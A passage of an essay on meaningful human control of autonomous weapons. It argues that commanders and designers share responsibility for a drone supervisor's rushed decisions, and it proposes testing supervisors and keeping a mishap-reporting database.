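| Arrives in time but leaves out the bus | Yes, but she doesn't know what she is choosing | Responsibility for a choice she didn't knowingly make |
| Arrives in time, but she has no authority to fire | Only by warning or moving the convoy | Part of the decision |
| Arrives with five others about different trucks | For one truck | One decision, and responsibility for six |

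The supervisor's choice between two options in a few seconds should count as a real decision, even though it fails Sharkey's conditions. Emergency doctors and pilots also make serious choices that quickly, and people usually hold them responsible for what they could have known. But the supervisor controls only that choice. Other people decided that she would face it, how much time she would have, and what her two options would be.

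Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall a philosophical example in which a captain tells a man named Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will be. On the reading they cite, responsibility traces back to the captain because he created the choice. If the truck carries a bomb, its driver bears most of the responsibility. But if the supervisor had only forty seconds because her commander gave her too many drones, the commander bears some of the responsibility for a bad outcome, whichever button she pressed.

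Testers can apply the idea of tracking to supervisors by running the earlier comparison of a full bus with an empty one on a whole group of them. If 80 per cent fire when the bus is empty and 78 per cent fire when it is full, the passengers' lives have almost no influence on whether supervisors fire, even if every supervisor answers in time.

The supervisor also has a duty before the mission. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think operators should check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must make this check possible. If she practises with six drones and finds that she can't keep up, she should be able to refuse to supervise more than three. If her commander overrules her, the record should name the commander as the person who accepted the risk.

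After an attack, investigators would need to know how many seconds the operator had to respond to the alert, what it displayed and how many other alerts were waiting. Deveraux proposes a reporting database for mishaps with autonomous weapons, modelled on the one for military aviation safety. If the database included late and unreadable alerts as well as mistaken attacks, the people who designed the handover would have to answer for their part in any failure.
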